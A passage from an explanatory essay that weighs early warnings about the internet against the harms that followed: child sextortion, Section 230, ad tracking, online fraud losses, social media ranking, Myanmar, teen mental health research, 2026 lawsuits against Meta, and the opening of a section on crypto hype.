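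About 1.4 million of the reports concerned online enticement, in which someone contacts a child to commit a sexual offence. These included an average of 137 reports a day of financial sextortion. In these cases, offenders, often using fake social media accounts, persuade a teenager to send a sexual picture and then demand money to keep it private. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who have killed themselves after falling victim to it.

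The harm is plainly large, but these numbers count reports, not children, and they don't measure how fast abuse is growing. Enticement reports rose 158 percent in a year partly because a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, required companies to submit them. Only 48 percent of the images were unique, because people share the same pictures repeatedly. More than 1.1 million reports came from an Amazon division that searched AI training data and supplied no information that could identify an offender or victim.

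Exon and his allies correctly predicted that children would be the victims and that the harm would be sexual. They were much less accurate about how it would happen. The act punished people for showing indecent material to children, whereas in sextortion the offender obtains pictures from the child. Child abuse images were already illegal in 1995. Financial sextortion also depends on phone cameras and instant payments, which teenagers did not have then.

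Other people described the danger more accurately. In 1994 NCMEC distributed a booklet by the journalist Lawrence Magid, *Child Safety on the Information Highway*, which advised children not to give out personal details online or arrange to meet strangers without a parent's permission. Its clear warning about adults contacting children proved correct, but it attracted far less attention than Rimm's percentages.

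### How Section 230 survived

The panic's most lasting result was a provision that many of its supporters had barely discussed. In May 1995, a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post about a brokerage firm, because Prodigy removed some posts and so acted like a publisher. In 1991, another court had found that CompuServe, which did not screen posts, was not liable. Together, the rulings meant that a company increased its legal risk by moderating posts.

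Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote an amendment to remove that risk. It barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher of something another person posted, and it protected services that remove offensive material in good faith. Cox and Wyden offered it as an alternative to Exon's approach, since it would leave companies free to filter. The House approved it 420 to 4, and negotiators put both measures into the final law, where the Cox-Wyden amendment became Section 230.

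The civil liberties groups that went to court in 1996 challenged only the bans on indecent material. When the Supreme Court struck those down in 1997, Section 230 remained in force. Later that year a federal appeals court ruled, in Zeran v. America Online, that Section 230 protected a service from liability even after being told that a post was false and damaging.

Congress had set out to restrict online content but ended up protecting the companies that carried it. This made it much easier to build businesses, including the social media companies founded a few years later, on material that strangers post. Hardly anyone had made a prediction about this result. Public argument had concentrated on the bans, which never took full effect.

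### Advertising and tracking

Tracking began as a convenience when Netscape, which made the leading web browser, introduced cookies in 1994. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer so it can recognise the computer later, for example to remember what is in a shopping basket.

A web page can also load parts of itself from other companies' computers, which is how advertising networks came to use cookies:

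1. Someone opens a news site, and the page fetches an advertisement from an advertising network.
2. The network sends the advertisement along with a cookie containing an identification number.
3. The person then opens a health site that uses the same network.
4. The browser sends the number back, and the network can now link both visits to one computer.

The record becomes more complete as more websites join the network. Advertisers pay more to reach people whose interests they know, so websites that offer free content have a reason to join.

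People who thought about the internet as a business foresaw much of this, but they didn't describe it as a danger. Esther Dyson, a technology investor and writer, predicted in 1995 that companies would give away online content to attract attention and sell other things. In November 1994 Hoffman and Novak, the academics who later criticized Rimm's study in detail, wrote in Wired that the internet might not develop further "without careful measurement of its users". Book and Frontani filed Dyson's statement under content and Hoffman and Novak's under economics, and neither under privacy.

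Their collection also contains the main warnings about privacy and spam:

| Who and when | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brock Meeks, journalist, 1994 | Privacy is about to be "roadkill" on the information superhighway | Right in spirit, but too vague to score |
| John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1994 | The US government could soon log every call and email without a warrant | Largely a hit. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that US intelligence had collected phone and email records in bulk, with a secret court's approval |
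| Stewart Baker, former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency, 1994 | The biggest threats to privacy will come from "what we reveal willingly" | A hit, and the closest to the way companies later collected data |
| Steven Levy, journalist, 1994 | Electronic money could leave a permanent record of everything people do | Partly a hit. Companies keep such records, mostly from card payments and browsing |
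| Tony Rutkowski, head of the Internet Society, 1994 | Widespread spam "will destroy the Network" | Wrong about the result. Spam grew enormously, and filters kept email usable |

Barlow and Levy worried about governments and payments, not advertising. Baker came closest to describing how the harm actually happened, while defending a government plan for encryption that the police and intelligence agencies could unlock. He argued that encryption would do little for privacy, because most private information leaks from organisations that people have willingly given it to. Privacy campaigners opposed him in that dispute and had little reason to take up his point.

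By Pool's standard, the period lacked a forecaster who combined Dyson's understanding of the market with Barlow's suspicion. Engineers came close in February 1997, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published a standard for cookies. It required browsers to block, by default, cookies that let outside companies follow people between websites. Netscape and Microsoft left those cookies switched on. The warning was precise and early enough to act on, and the remedy was a change to a default setting, but the companies that could make that change depended on customers who wanted the advertising.

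The general public heard about tracking only at the end of the internet's hype phase. In 1999 DoubleClick, the largest advertising network, bought a company that held the names, addresses and shopping records of millions of American households, planning to link them to its records of people's browsing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to regulators in February 2000, and DoubleClick dropped the plan within weeks. The campaign delayed the harm by about sixteen years. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008 and kept browsing records apart from personal records until 2016, when it changed its privacy policy to allow combining them.

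The damage from tracking is hard to measure because most people never learn who has seen their records, but individual cases show how those records can be used. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used location data from a dating app to trace the movements of a senior American priest, who resigned. The data was commercially available, so stronger security would not have helped.

### Weak security

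Security specialists warned about the internet's design before most people had heard of the internet. Its founders built it for universities and government laboratories whose staff largely trusted one another. In 1989 Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that many computers accepted messages as genuine based on the sender's address, which an attacker could forge. Email had a similar weakness, since the original system let senders put any name on a message.

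The US National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) warned that thieves could steal more with a computer than with a gun, and that terrorists might one day do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. In May 1998, seven members of the Boston hacker group L0pht told a Senate committee that they could shut down the internet in half an hour.

These people had good evidence and an audience in Washington, so lack of publicity can't fully explain why so little changed. Checking identities would have made the internet slower to join and harder to use when companies were competing to sign up customers, and the people who would eventually lose money did not choose the design. One of the main themes in the expert comments summarised in Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) was that security is generally not designers' first concern.

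### What online crime costs now

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. The figures come from 1,008,597 filed complaints, with an average loss of $20,699 per complaint. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, or 85 percent of the losses, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

| Type of crime | Reported losses in 2025 |
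|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.1 billion |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million |

Software break-ins account for less of these losses than the security warnings might suggest. Personal and other data breaches together come to about $1.7 billion, or 8 percent of the total. Most of the money went to criminals who deceived someone. In business email compromise, they typically pose as a manager or supplier and ask an employee to pay an invoice into a new account. Bellovin had described forged identity as a weakness in machines, but criminals made the most money by using it on people.

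The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces US consumer protection law, counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses in 2025, also a record. Its total includes scams that began with a phone call, and it overlaps with the FBI's, so adding the two would count some losses twice. Allowing for the many victims who never report a scam, the FTC has estimated that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. This upper estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how many victims don't report.

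Some scammers also pay for online advertising. The targeting that helps a shoe company find likely buyers can help them find likely victims, and the platform earns money from both. Quartz (2026) reported that scams starting on social media cost victims more than $2.1 billion in 2025, eight times the 2020 figure and more than for any other means of contact. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta, Facebook's owner, let suspicious advertisers collect up to 32 automated strikes for financial fraud before banning them.

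### Surveys of experts

From 2004 onwards, Pew and Elon regularly asked internet experts what would happen over the following decade or so. Participation was voluntary, so the percentages describe only those who replied. The first survey, reported in *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005), put a series of predictions to 1,286 people. The most widely supported was that "at least one devastating attack" would hit the country's information networks or power grid within ten years. Sixty-six percent agreed, 11 percent disagreed, 7 percent challenged the wording and 16 percent did not answer.

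The prediction's wording makes it nearly impossible to score. Simson Garfinkel, a security specialist, replied that a devastating attack already happened every six to twelve months, unless "devastating" implied deaths. By that looser meaning, the prediction was already true when it was made. The science writer Fred Hapgood thought the internet was too decentralised for an attack to shut it down for even a day.

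The warning of a devastating attack on the American internet or power grid did not come true in the ordinary sense of "devastating", as nobody had disabled either by October 2014, when Pew Research Center reviewed the decade. Pew listed attacks on Georgian government websites during the 2008 war with Russia, the Stuxnet worm aimed at Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and the theft of data on 76 million households from the bank JPMorgan Chase. Companies and governments spent heavily on defence throughout the period, so it is unclear whether the warning was a false alarm or their spending prevented the harm.

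In 2014, Pew asked whether a major cyber attack would have caused widespread harm to a nation's security by 2025. It defined widespread harm as significant loss of life or losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Of 1,642 respondents, 61 percent said yes. No single attack clearly met the definition. The most expensive was probably NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017. It cost about $10 billion across many countries, according to a White House estimate.

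Yet losses did reach the tens of billions, through about a million separate crimes a year in the FBI's figures alone. The experts had roughly predicted the size of the harm, but they expected it to come from one catastrophe. Jeremy Epstein of the research institute SRI International came closer in 2014, when he predicted billions of dollars of damage to industry and utilities and wrote that "because it ramps up slowly, it will be accepted as just another cost".

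The 2004 survey did better on surveillance. About 59 percent of respondents agreed that devices in clothes, cars and phones would allow governments and businesses to watch people more closely, and that arrests would increase as a result. Susan Crawford, a law professor, predicted that most of the watching would be private and that companies would use it for increasingly personal marketing. She was right about the marketing but wrong to expect companies to keep the data from governments. She wrote a decade after cookies appeared, when advertising networks were already large. Even then, when Fox and colleagues asked the experts what had unpleasantly surprised them since the mid-1990s, they mainly named slow change in schools and politics and unequal access to the internet.

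A later survey, in 2009 and 2010, asked the experts whether the internet would make people smarter by 2020. The writer Nicholas Carr had argued in The Atlantic in 2008 that constant searching and browsing were weakening his ability to concentrate. Given two versions of 2020, 81 percent of the experts chose the one in which the internet had made people smarter and Carr was wrong, and 16 percent chose the one in which he was right.

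Vogels, Rainie and Anderson returned to this question in *Predicting the Internet* (2020), when the date arrived. They cite a 2019 review in World Psychiatry that found signs of harm to attention, and some support for the view that the internet lets people draw on far more than they have memorised. Carr told them that research had strengthened his case, pointing to experiments in which simply having a phone present reduced people's working memory. Later attempts to repeat those experiments have had mixed results, so it is still unclear whether Carr was right. The 81 percent were too confident, since there is no good evidence that the internet has raised intelligence overall, and the survey did not specify how to measure it.

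Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued against Carr, said in 2020 that both sides had debated what the internet would do to thinking and ignored the more important question of what it would do to feelings. "Google wasn't the real villain," he said. He considered Facebook and Twitter far more dangerous because they demand attention and provoke strong reactions. He also regretted assuming that it was always good for the internet to bring marginalised groups together, when some groups are marginal because they are harmful.

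Cascio's account is a little hard on his colleagues. In the 2004 survey, 48 percent agreed that political and religious zealots and groups advocating violence would grow as their networks flourished online, and only 22 percent disagreed. But only 32 percent expected most people to use the internet to filter out opposing political views. Both questions assumed that users would choose whom they associated with and what they read. Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had correctly predicted growing polarisation in the 2007–08 survey, told Vogels and colleagues that her forecast had not accounted for feeds in which software chooses what each person sees, because they were not yet a powerful social force.

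## Social media: harms that came with scale and automated ranking

Most early critics of social media warned about harms that were already possible on a small network, such as strangers approaching children. Several of the worst later harms required hundreds of millions of users and software that chose what each of them saw. When Facebook opened in February 2004, it was a website where Harvard students could look one another up. Students could harass each other on it, but no army could have used it to turn a country against a minority, as Myanmar's army did about a decade later.

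### How a ranked feed can cause harm

The share of American adults using social media rose from 5 percent in 2005 to 79 percent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association, and Facebook reached a billion users in October 2012. At that scale, even rare behaviour involves many people. If one user in 100,000 wants to organise attacks on a minority, a college network of 20,000 people probably includes none of them, while a network of a billion includes about 10,000, who can find one another.

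Advertising gave the companies a reason to keep people scrolling. Users pay nothing, so revenue depends on how many advertisements they see, which depends on how long they stay. If each of a billion users stays one more minute a day, a company has more than 16 million more hours of attention to sell daily.

To hold users' attention, social media companies began ranking posts. Facebook introduced its News Feed, a single page of friends' activity, in September 2006. By 2013, the company said, an average user had about 1,500 posts waiting on each visit, so software put the ones most likely to interest that user at the top. Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021 show that, after a 2018 change, Facebook's ranking gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or plain reshare, and 30 for a long comment.

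Under those rules, a holiday photograph with 200 likes scores 200. A post attacking immigrants with 50 likes, 10 plain reshares and 20 long comments scores 50 + 50 + 600, or 700, even if most of the comments object to it. The real system also weighed how close the users were and predicted their responses in advance, but it could still rank the angry post higher without anyone at Facebook wanting more anger.

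People who post for a living notice what spreads and produce more of it. Facebook researchers reported in 2019 that one Polish political party blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking change for a shift in the party's posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. This shift gave the ranking software more negative posts to choose from.

Experiments support parts of this account. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 percent of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the newest. Effects on opinions are harder to find. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the apps, but their political views did not become measurably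 less polarised. The experiment could not test the whole process, because people writing posts were still competing for attention in everyone else's ranked feeds.

Hardly anyone described this process in advance, as one forecaster admitted in the 2020 look-back at expert surveys. Two people came fairly close during the hype phase. In November 2009 danah boyd, who studied teenagers' lives online, told a technology conference that gossip and violence attract people much as sugar and fat do, and that the result could be "the psychological equivalent of obesity". In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the campaigner Eli Pariser warned that personalised ranking would hide opposing views. He identified the right software but expected more isolation than researchers later found. In 2020 about half of what a typical American Facebook user saw came from like-minded sources and about 15 percent from opposing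 ones.

### Predators on MySpace

In the mid-2000s the main public worry about social media was sexual predators on MySpace, then the largest social network. The television series *To Catch a Predator* showed men arriving to meet decoys who had posed online as children. In June 2006 the family of a 14-year-old girl in Texas sued MySpace for $30 million, saying that a man she met there had assaulted her. A month later the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made schools and libraries block social networks, but the Senate never passed it.

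Campaigners often said that one in five children had received a sexual approach online. The figure came from the same survey by David Finkelhor and colleagues that had measured unwanted pornography in 1999 and 2000, before MySpace existed. Other minors made 48 percent of those approaches and adults made 24 percent. In the remaining cases, the children didn't know the person's age.

State attorneys general agreed on safety principles with MySpace in January 2008, and the Internet Safety Technical Task Force began work a month later. Its 29 members included internet companies, charities and academics, according to the Berkman Center's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report*. The attorneys general wanted to know which technologies could protect children, but the Task Force decided that it first had to establish what the dangers were. A board chaired by boyd reviewed the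 research.

*Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008) concluded that bullying and harassment, mostly by other children, were the most frequent threats. In the criminal cases researchers had studied, victims were typically teenagers who knew they were meeting an adult man for sex. A child's family life and state of mind predicted risk better than which websites the child used.

Several attorneys general objected that this played down the danger. They had some grounds, since MySpace, Facebook and Google sat on the Task Force. The Task Force acknowledged that much of the research on predators predated social networks, and that its members had not all agreed on the report.

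Its findings were probably right for 2008, but the networks then began suggesting accounts to follow. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission released a 2019 internal presentation about Instagram from Facebook, its owner. According to the presentation, minors made up 27 percent of the accounts Instagram suggested to adults who behaved like groomers, compared with 7 percent of those it suggested to adults in general. Software that recommends more of whatever a person already looks at will suggest minors to such adults unless someone prevents it.

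In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children show that sextortion has also grown into a large crime. The alarm of 2006 was therefore right about the victims and the kind of harm, though it exaggerated how common the harm was at the time. The proposed remedy would have done little, because children mostly meet these offenders on their own phones.

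### Privacy warnings and the Beacon affair

Academics gave more exact warnings about privacy. In 2005 Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti examined more than 4,000 Facebook profiles at Carnegie Mellon, their own university. About 88 percent showed a birth date, 51 percent an address and 40 percent a phone number, and almost nobody had changed the settings that made all this visible. Gross and Acquisti warned that strangers could use the information to stalk students, identify them in photographs elsewhere, or guess their Social Security numbers. In 2009 they tested whether they could guess the numbers from a person's date and state of birth, and got the first five digits right on the first attempt for 44 percent of people born after 1988.

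In November 2007, Facebook launched Beacon, an advertising system that told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. One man's wife learned from Facebook that he had bought her a diamond ring as a surprise. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against Beacon, and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised within a month. In 2009, Facebook agreed to close Beacon as part of a $9.5 million settlement.

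The protest succeeded because Beacon published the information it collected. Few people noticed that Facebook still let outside apps collect data about users' friends. About 270,000 people installed one personality quiz, and through it the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people, or about 320 for each person who had consented. Newspapers revealed this in 2018. Gross and Acquisti had foreseen that profiles would leak, but they worried mainly about strangers looking up individuals, and the largest leak exposed millions of people at once. New Mexico has since won a $25 billion data-privacy judgment against Meta, as Keller (2026) notes in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*.

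### Praise during the uprisings, and Morozov's dissent

Praise for social media peaked between 2009 and 2011. When Iranians protested against a disputed election in June 2009, the US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so the protesters could keep posting. A former White House official proposed Twitter for the Nobel Peace Prize. In February 2011 Wael Ghonim, a Google employee whose Facebook page had helped start the Egyptian uprising, said that giving a society the internet was enough to liberate it.

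Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, published *The Net Delusion* in January 2011, just as the protests in Egypt began. He argued that authoritarian governments would use the same networks to watch their opponents, spread propaganda and keep everyone else entertained. He pointed out that the Iranian authorities had put protesters' photographs online and asked the public to identify them.

Morozov's warning came true. Egypt's government later jailed people for Facebook posts, and Ghonim said publicly that he had been wrong. But Morozov's opponents were partly right. Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson surveyed about 1,000 people who had joined the Cairo protests and found that social media users were much more likely to have gone on the first day, when it was most dangerous. Morozov focused on what governments would do with the networks and said less about what the companies' own software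 would do.

### Myanmar

Most people in Myanmar first went online through Facebook. The price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50 after foreign phone companies arrived in 2014, and by 2018 the country had around 20 million Facebook accounts. The New York Times reported that year that as many as 700 people had worked on a secret military operation on the site. They ran pages that appeared to be about pop stars and other celebrities, built up large audiences, and used the pages to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority.

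In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council estimated in 2018 that at least 10,000 people had died, and called for courts to try senior commanders for genocide. The mission described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response as slow and ineffective. In November 2018, Facebook conceded that it had not done enough.

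The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar did not measure how much of the violence Facebook had caused. It asked for an independent study and regretted that the company could not supply data on hate speech in the country. Soldiers had driven out Rohingya in large numbers as early as 1978, so some of the violence would probably have happened without Facebook. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's ranking had actively promoted the hatred. The army clearly used Facebook, but it is much less clear how many attacks depended on it, or whether a feed that showed the newest posts first would have made a difference.

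According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, researchers and campaigners repeatedly warned Facebook about the danger in Myanmar from 2013. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working there, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform risked playing the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Early that year, only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. The warnings were specific and correct, but they came after social media's hype phase and mostly in private meetings, so Myanmar counts as a harm that the public discussion of 2004 to 2012 failed to predict.

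### Organised election manipulation

A clear early warning of election manipulation came from Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj of Wellesley College, who studied the January 2010 special election for the US Senate in Massachusetts. In a little over two hours, nine new Twitter accounts sent more than 900 messages attacking one candidate, and other users passed them on to an audience of perhaps 60,000. Metaxas and Mustafaraj warned that anyone could cheaply make political messages prominent this way.

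Six years later the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, did the same thing on a far larger scale. Facebook estimated that the agency's posts may have reached 126 million people. Researchers at Oxford University found organised manipulation of social media by governments or political parties in 28 countries in 2017 and 81 by 2020.

The evidence that manipulation changes votes is much weaker. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of American Twitter users to the Russian posts that had appeared in their feeds in 2016. One percent of users, mostly people who were already strongly Republican, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. The study found no meaningful effect on attitudes or votes, though it covered only Twitter and the Russian accounts. The warning that manipulation would spread was correct, but nobody has shown that manipulation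 decided a national election.

### Teenagers' mental health

In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression", which it thought could develop in children and teenagers who spend a great deal of time on social media. Critics quickly replied that there was little evidence for it. The warning came in the hype phase and named a harm and the group at risk, so it should be possible to judge whether it was right.

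American teenagers became unhappier. In government surveys, 36 percent of high-school girls reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in 2011, 57 percent in 2021 and 53 percent in 2023. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media. But many other things changed in those years, and unhappiness may also lead teenagers to turn to their phones.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, found a way around this problem. Facebook had reached American colleges in batches from 2004, so they matched the dates to a long-running survey of students' health and calculated

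effect = (change at colleges that had just got Facebook) − (change at colleges still waiting for it)

Subtracting the change among students without Facebook removes influences common to all students, such as the economy. Mental health got worse where Facebook had arrived. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports increases of 9 percent in depression and 12 percent in generalised anxiety disorder, and gives unfavourable comparison with other students as the likely cause. Makarin told his university that students with longer exposure seemed to suffer more, according to *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* in The Times of Israel.

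The method assumes that the two groups of colleges would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is uncertain because Facebook generally went to more selective colleges first. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that the Facebook of those years had no feed of content and no general photo sharing, so it may be a poor guide to Instagram or TikTok. If Braghieri and colleagues are right, their result also goes against the idea that serious harms needed scale and ranking, because this harm appeared on campus networks that had neither.

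Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,700 American adults and paid a random group of them to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. In 2025 they published results from a similar trial, run before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users. Christopher Ferguson (2024), a long-standing sceptic, pooled 27 experiments on social media and judged the overall effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

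The best-known reassuring study is from 2019. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists then at Oxford, analysed surveys of about 355,000 teenagers in thousands of different ways, so that the answer would not depend on one arbitrary choice. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in wellbeing. Scientific American wrote that eating potatoes had nearly as large an effect.

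The two sides seem further apart than they are, partly because they use different units. A standard deviation measures how much people typically vary. If the averages of two equal-sized groups differ by *d* standard deviations, group membership explains roughly *d*² ÷ 4 of the variation. The table uses this formula to show the main results in both units.

| Study | Comparison | Difference (standard deviations) | Variation explained |
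|---|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Colleges with and without Facebook | 0.085 | 0.18% |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 | Leaving Facebook for four weeks or staying | 0.09 | 0.20% |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Leaving for six weeks or for one | 0.06 (Facebook), 0.04 (Instagram) | 0.09%, 0.04% |
| Ferguson | 27 pooled experiments | 0.09 | 0.19% |
| Orben and Przybylski | Heavier and lighter users of technology | At most 0.13 | At most 0.4% |

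The study most often cited as proof of harm found a smaller effect than the upper limit in the study most often cited as reassurance. The two sides disagree partly about whether effects of this size are causal and partly about whether they matter.

A small average change can matter in a large population. Suppose 10 percent of teenagers have symptoms above some clinical threshold, symptoms follow a bell curve, and everyone's symptoms worsen by 0.085 standard deviations. The share above the threshold rises to about 11.6 percent. Among 10 million teenagers, that is nearly 160,000 more cases, although the average teenager would barely notice a change.

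None of the experiments in the table can settle how social media affects children. Allcott and colleagues studied adults, and people who stay off Instagram for six weeks still have friends who use it. Studies that follow children over time have had conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from age nine or ten. When a child's use of social media rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. University of Manchester researchers followed 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and reported in early 2026 that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression. Court filings unsealed in late 2025 describe a Meta experiment, begun in 2019, in which people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta stopped the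 project and says its method was flawed.

### Whether past panics lower the odds

Orben has also argued that the whole debate follows an old pattern. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with Mary Preston, a paediatrician who in 1941 judged more than half of the children she studied to be severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar alarms had greeted novels, and others followed about comic books, television and video games. Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

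1. A new technology spreads among children, and the public connects it to some existing worry, such as delinquency.
2. Politicians gain by sounding concerned, and hand the search for answers to scientists.
3. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the technology harms children in general.
4. Results arrive too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology appears, and the worry moves on to that.

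Other writers use this history to argue for restraint. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) urges policymakers to pause new laws aimed at generative AI until the panic subsides.

A long run of false alarms should lower our estimate of the chance that the next one is true. If all six earlier alarms, about novels, film, radio, comics, television and video games, were false, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate from a short run, puts that chance at (true alarms + 1) ÷ (total alarms + 2), which is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5 percent. If the findings of studies on social media would be four times as likely if it harms teenagers as if it doesn't, the odds rise from 1:7 to 4:7, a chance of 36 percent. The factor of four is invented, but it shows that moderately good evidence would nearly triple the estimate and still leave the alarm more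 likely false than true.

The run of supposed false alarms is also doubtful. By Orben's own account, earlier panics ended because something newer came along, not because research settled them, so most remain undecided. The list also leaves out justified alarms about products popular with the young, such as the campaign against teenage smoking, because nobody calls those panics. Unlike a radio station, which broadcast the same programme to everyone, a ranked feed adjusts to each child.

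Historically, parents and politicians have become alarmed whether or not a technology was dangerous, so their alarm is weak evidence either way. The argument therefore has to rest on studies. Orben does not claim that social media is harmless, and she expects truly harmful technologies to come in time if they have not already. She wants policymakers to act early on incomplete evidence, monitor the results and correct course, because waiting for certainty lets a technology become too entrenched to change.

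### Verdicts and age limits

Courts and legislatures have acted without waiting for a scientific answer. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. It awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 percent. Her lawyers got around Section 230's protection for user posts by challenging the design of the apps, including infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies had appealed by mid-July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

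The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked the jurors whether YouTube's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm" to one person, so the verdict does not answer the researchers' question about teenagers in general. A product can badly hurt a few people while barely affecting the average, and a jury can reasonably find that it hurt this plaintiff without knowing its wider effect. The defence pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a cause. Suits against chatbot makers now raise the same question of causation.

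Meta settled a larger case before the jury reached a verdict. In August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial that four states had brought, it agreed with 51 attorneys general to pay at least $12 billion, and $5 billion more if competitors accept similar terms. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. Spread over ten years, the full $17 billion is less than 1 percent of that revenue a year. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), so this settlement also leaves the causal question open.

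The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms. Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide like counts from them and offer a feed without personalised ranking. If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour. Meta wants its rivals to agree, and argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another".

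TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later, on terms that Keller considers weaker. Texas made a $1 billion deal with Meta, and Florida is still suing. Keller's larger objection is that states are using private agreements to obtain many rules that the First Amendment would forbid them to impose by law, and that the affected teenagers have no chance to contest these agreements. Thousands of suits by families and school districts remain.

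Australia has gone further than any American state. Since 10 December 2025, it has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government said in January 2026 that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That month, France's National Assembly voted to ban social media for children under 15. Denmark's government had already announced plans for a similar limit.

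Australia's law is like the Facebook roll-out in reverse, but its effects are harder to study. The ban took effect nationwide on one day, so researchers can't compare teenagers under the ban with Australian teenagers still waiting for it. They must use other countries or children who evade the ban as the comparison.

Studies have not yet settled whether the paediatricians' 2011 warning about social media was right. If heavy use causes depression in a meaningful number of teenagers, the warning was right and came before most of the harm. If unhappy teenagers simply spend more time online, it was a false alarm that governments on three continents have acted on.

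## Crypto: losses caused by the hype itself

Hype about cryptocurrencies contributed to people's losses, because those who believed the claims about a coin often bought some. By contrast, people lost nothing by believing the exaggerated claims about Facebook in 2010.

Bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency, started in January 2009. Its designer, known only as Satoshi Nakamoto, wanted to let people pay each other online without a bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of one public ledger of payments, and some of their owners, called miners, compete to add each new batch in return for new bitcoins. The price rose from $1 in February 2011 to $69,000 in November 2021, with several crashes on the way.

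### From rising prices to losses

Each boom went roughly like this:

1. The price rises, and newspapers report on people who have become rich.
2. The publicity attracts people who have never bought before, and their purchases push the price up further.
3. Earlier holders sell to them.
4. Swindlers set up alongside, because many people now want to send money to something they don't understand and expect unusually large gains from it.
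5. The supply of newcomers runs low, the price falls, and the latest buyers take the loss.

A bitcoin earns nothing, so a seller's money can come only from a buyer. If Ann buys a coin from its creator for $100 and sells it to Ben for $1,000, and Ben sells it to Carla for $10,000, Carla's money covers the creator's $100, Ann's $900 profit and Ben's $9,000 profit. A company's shareholders, by contrast, can as a group take out more than they put in, because the company can pay dividends out of what its customers spend.

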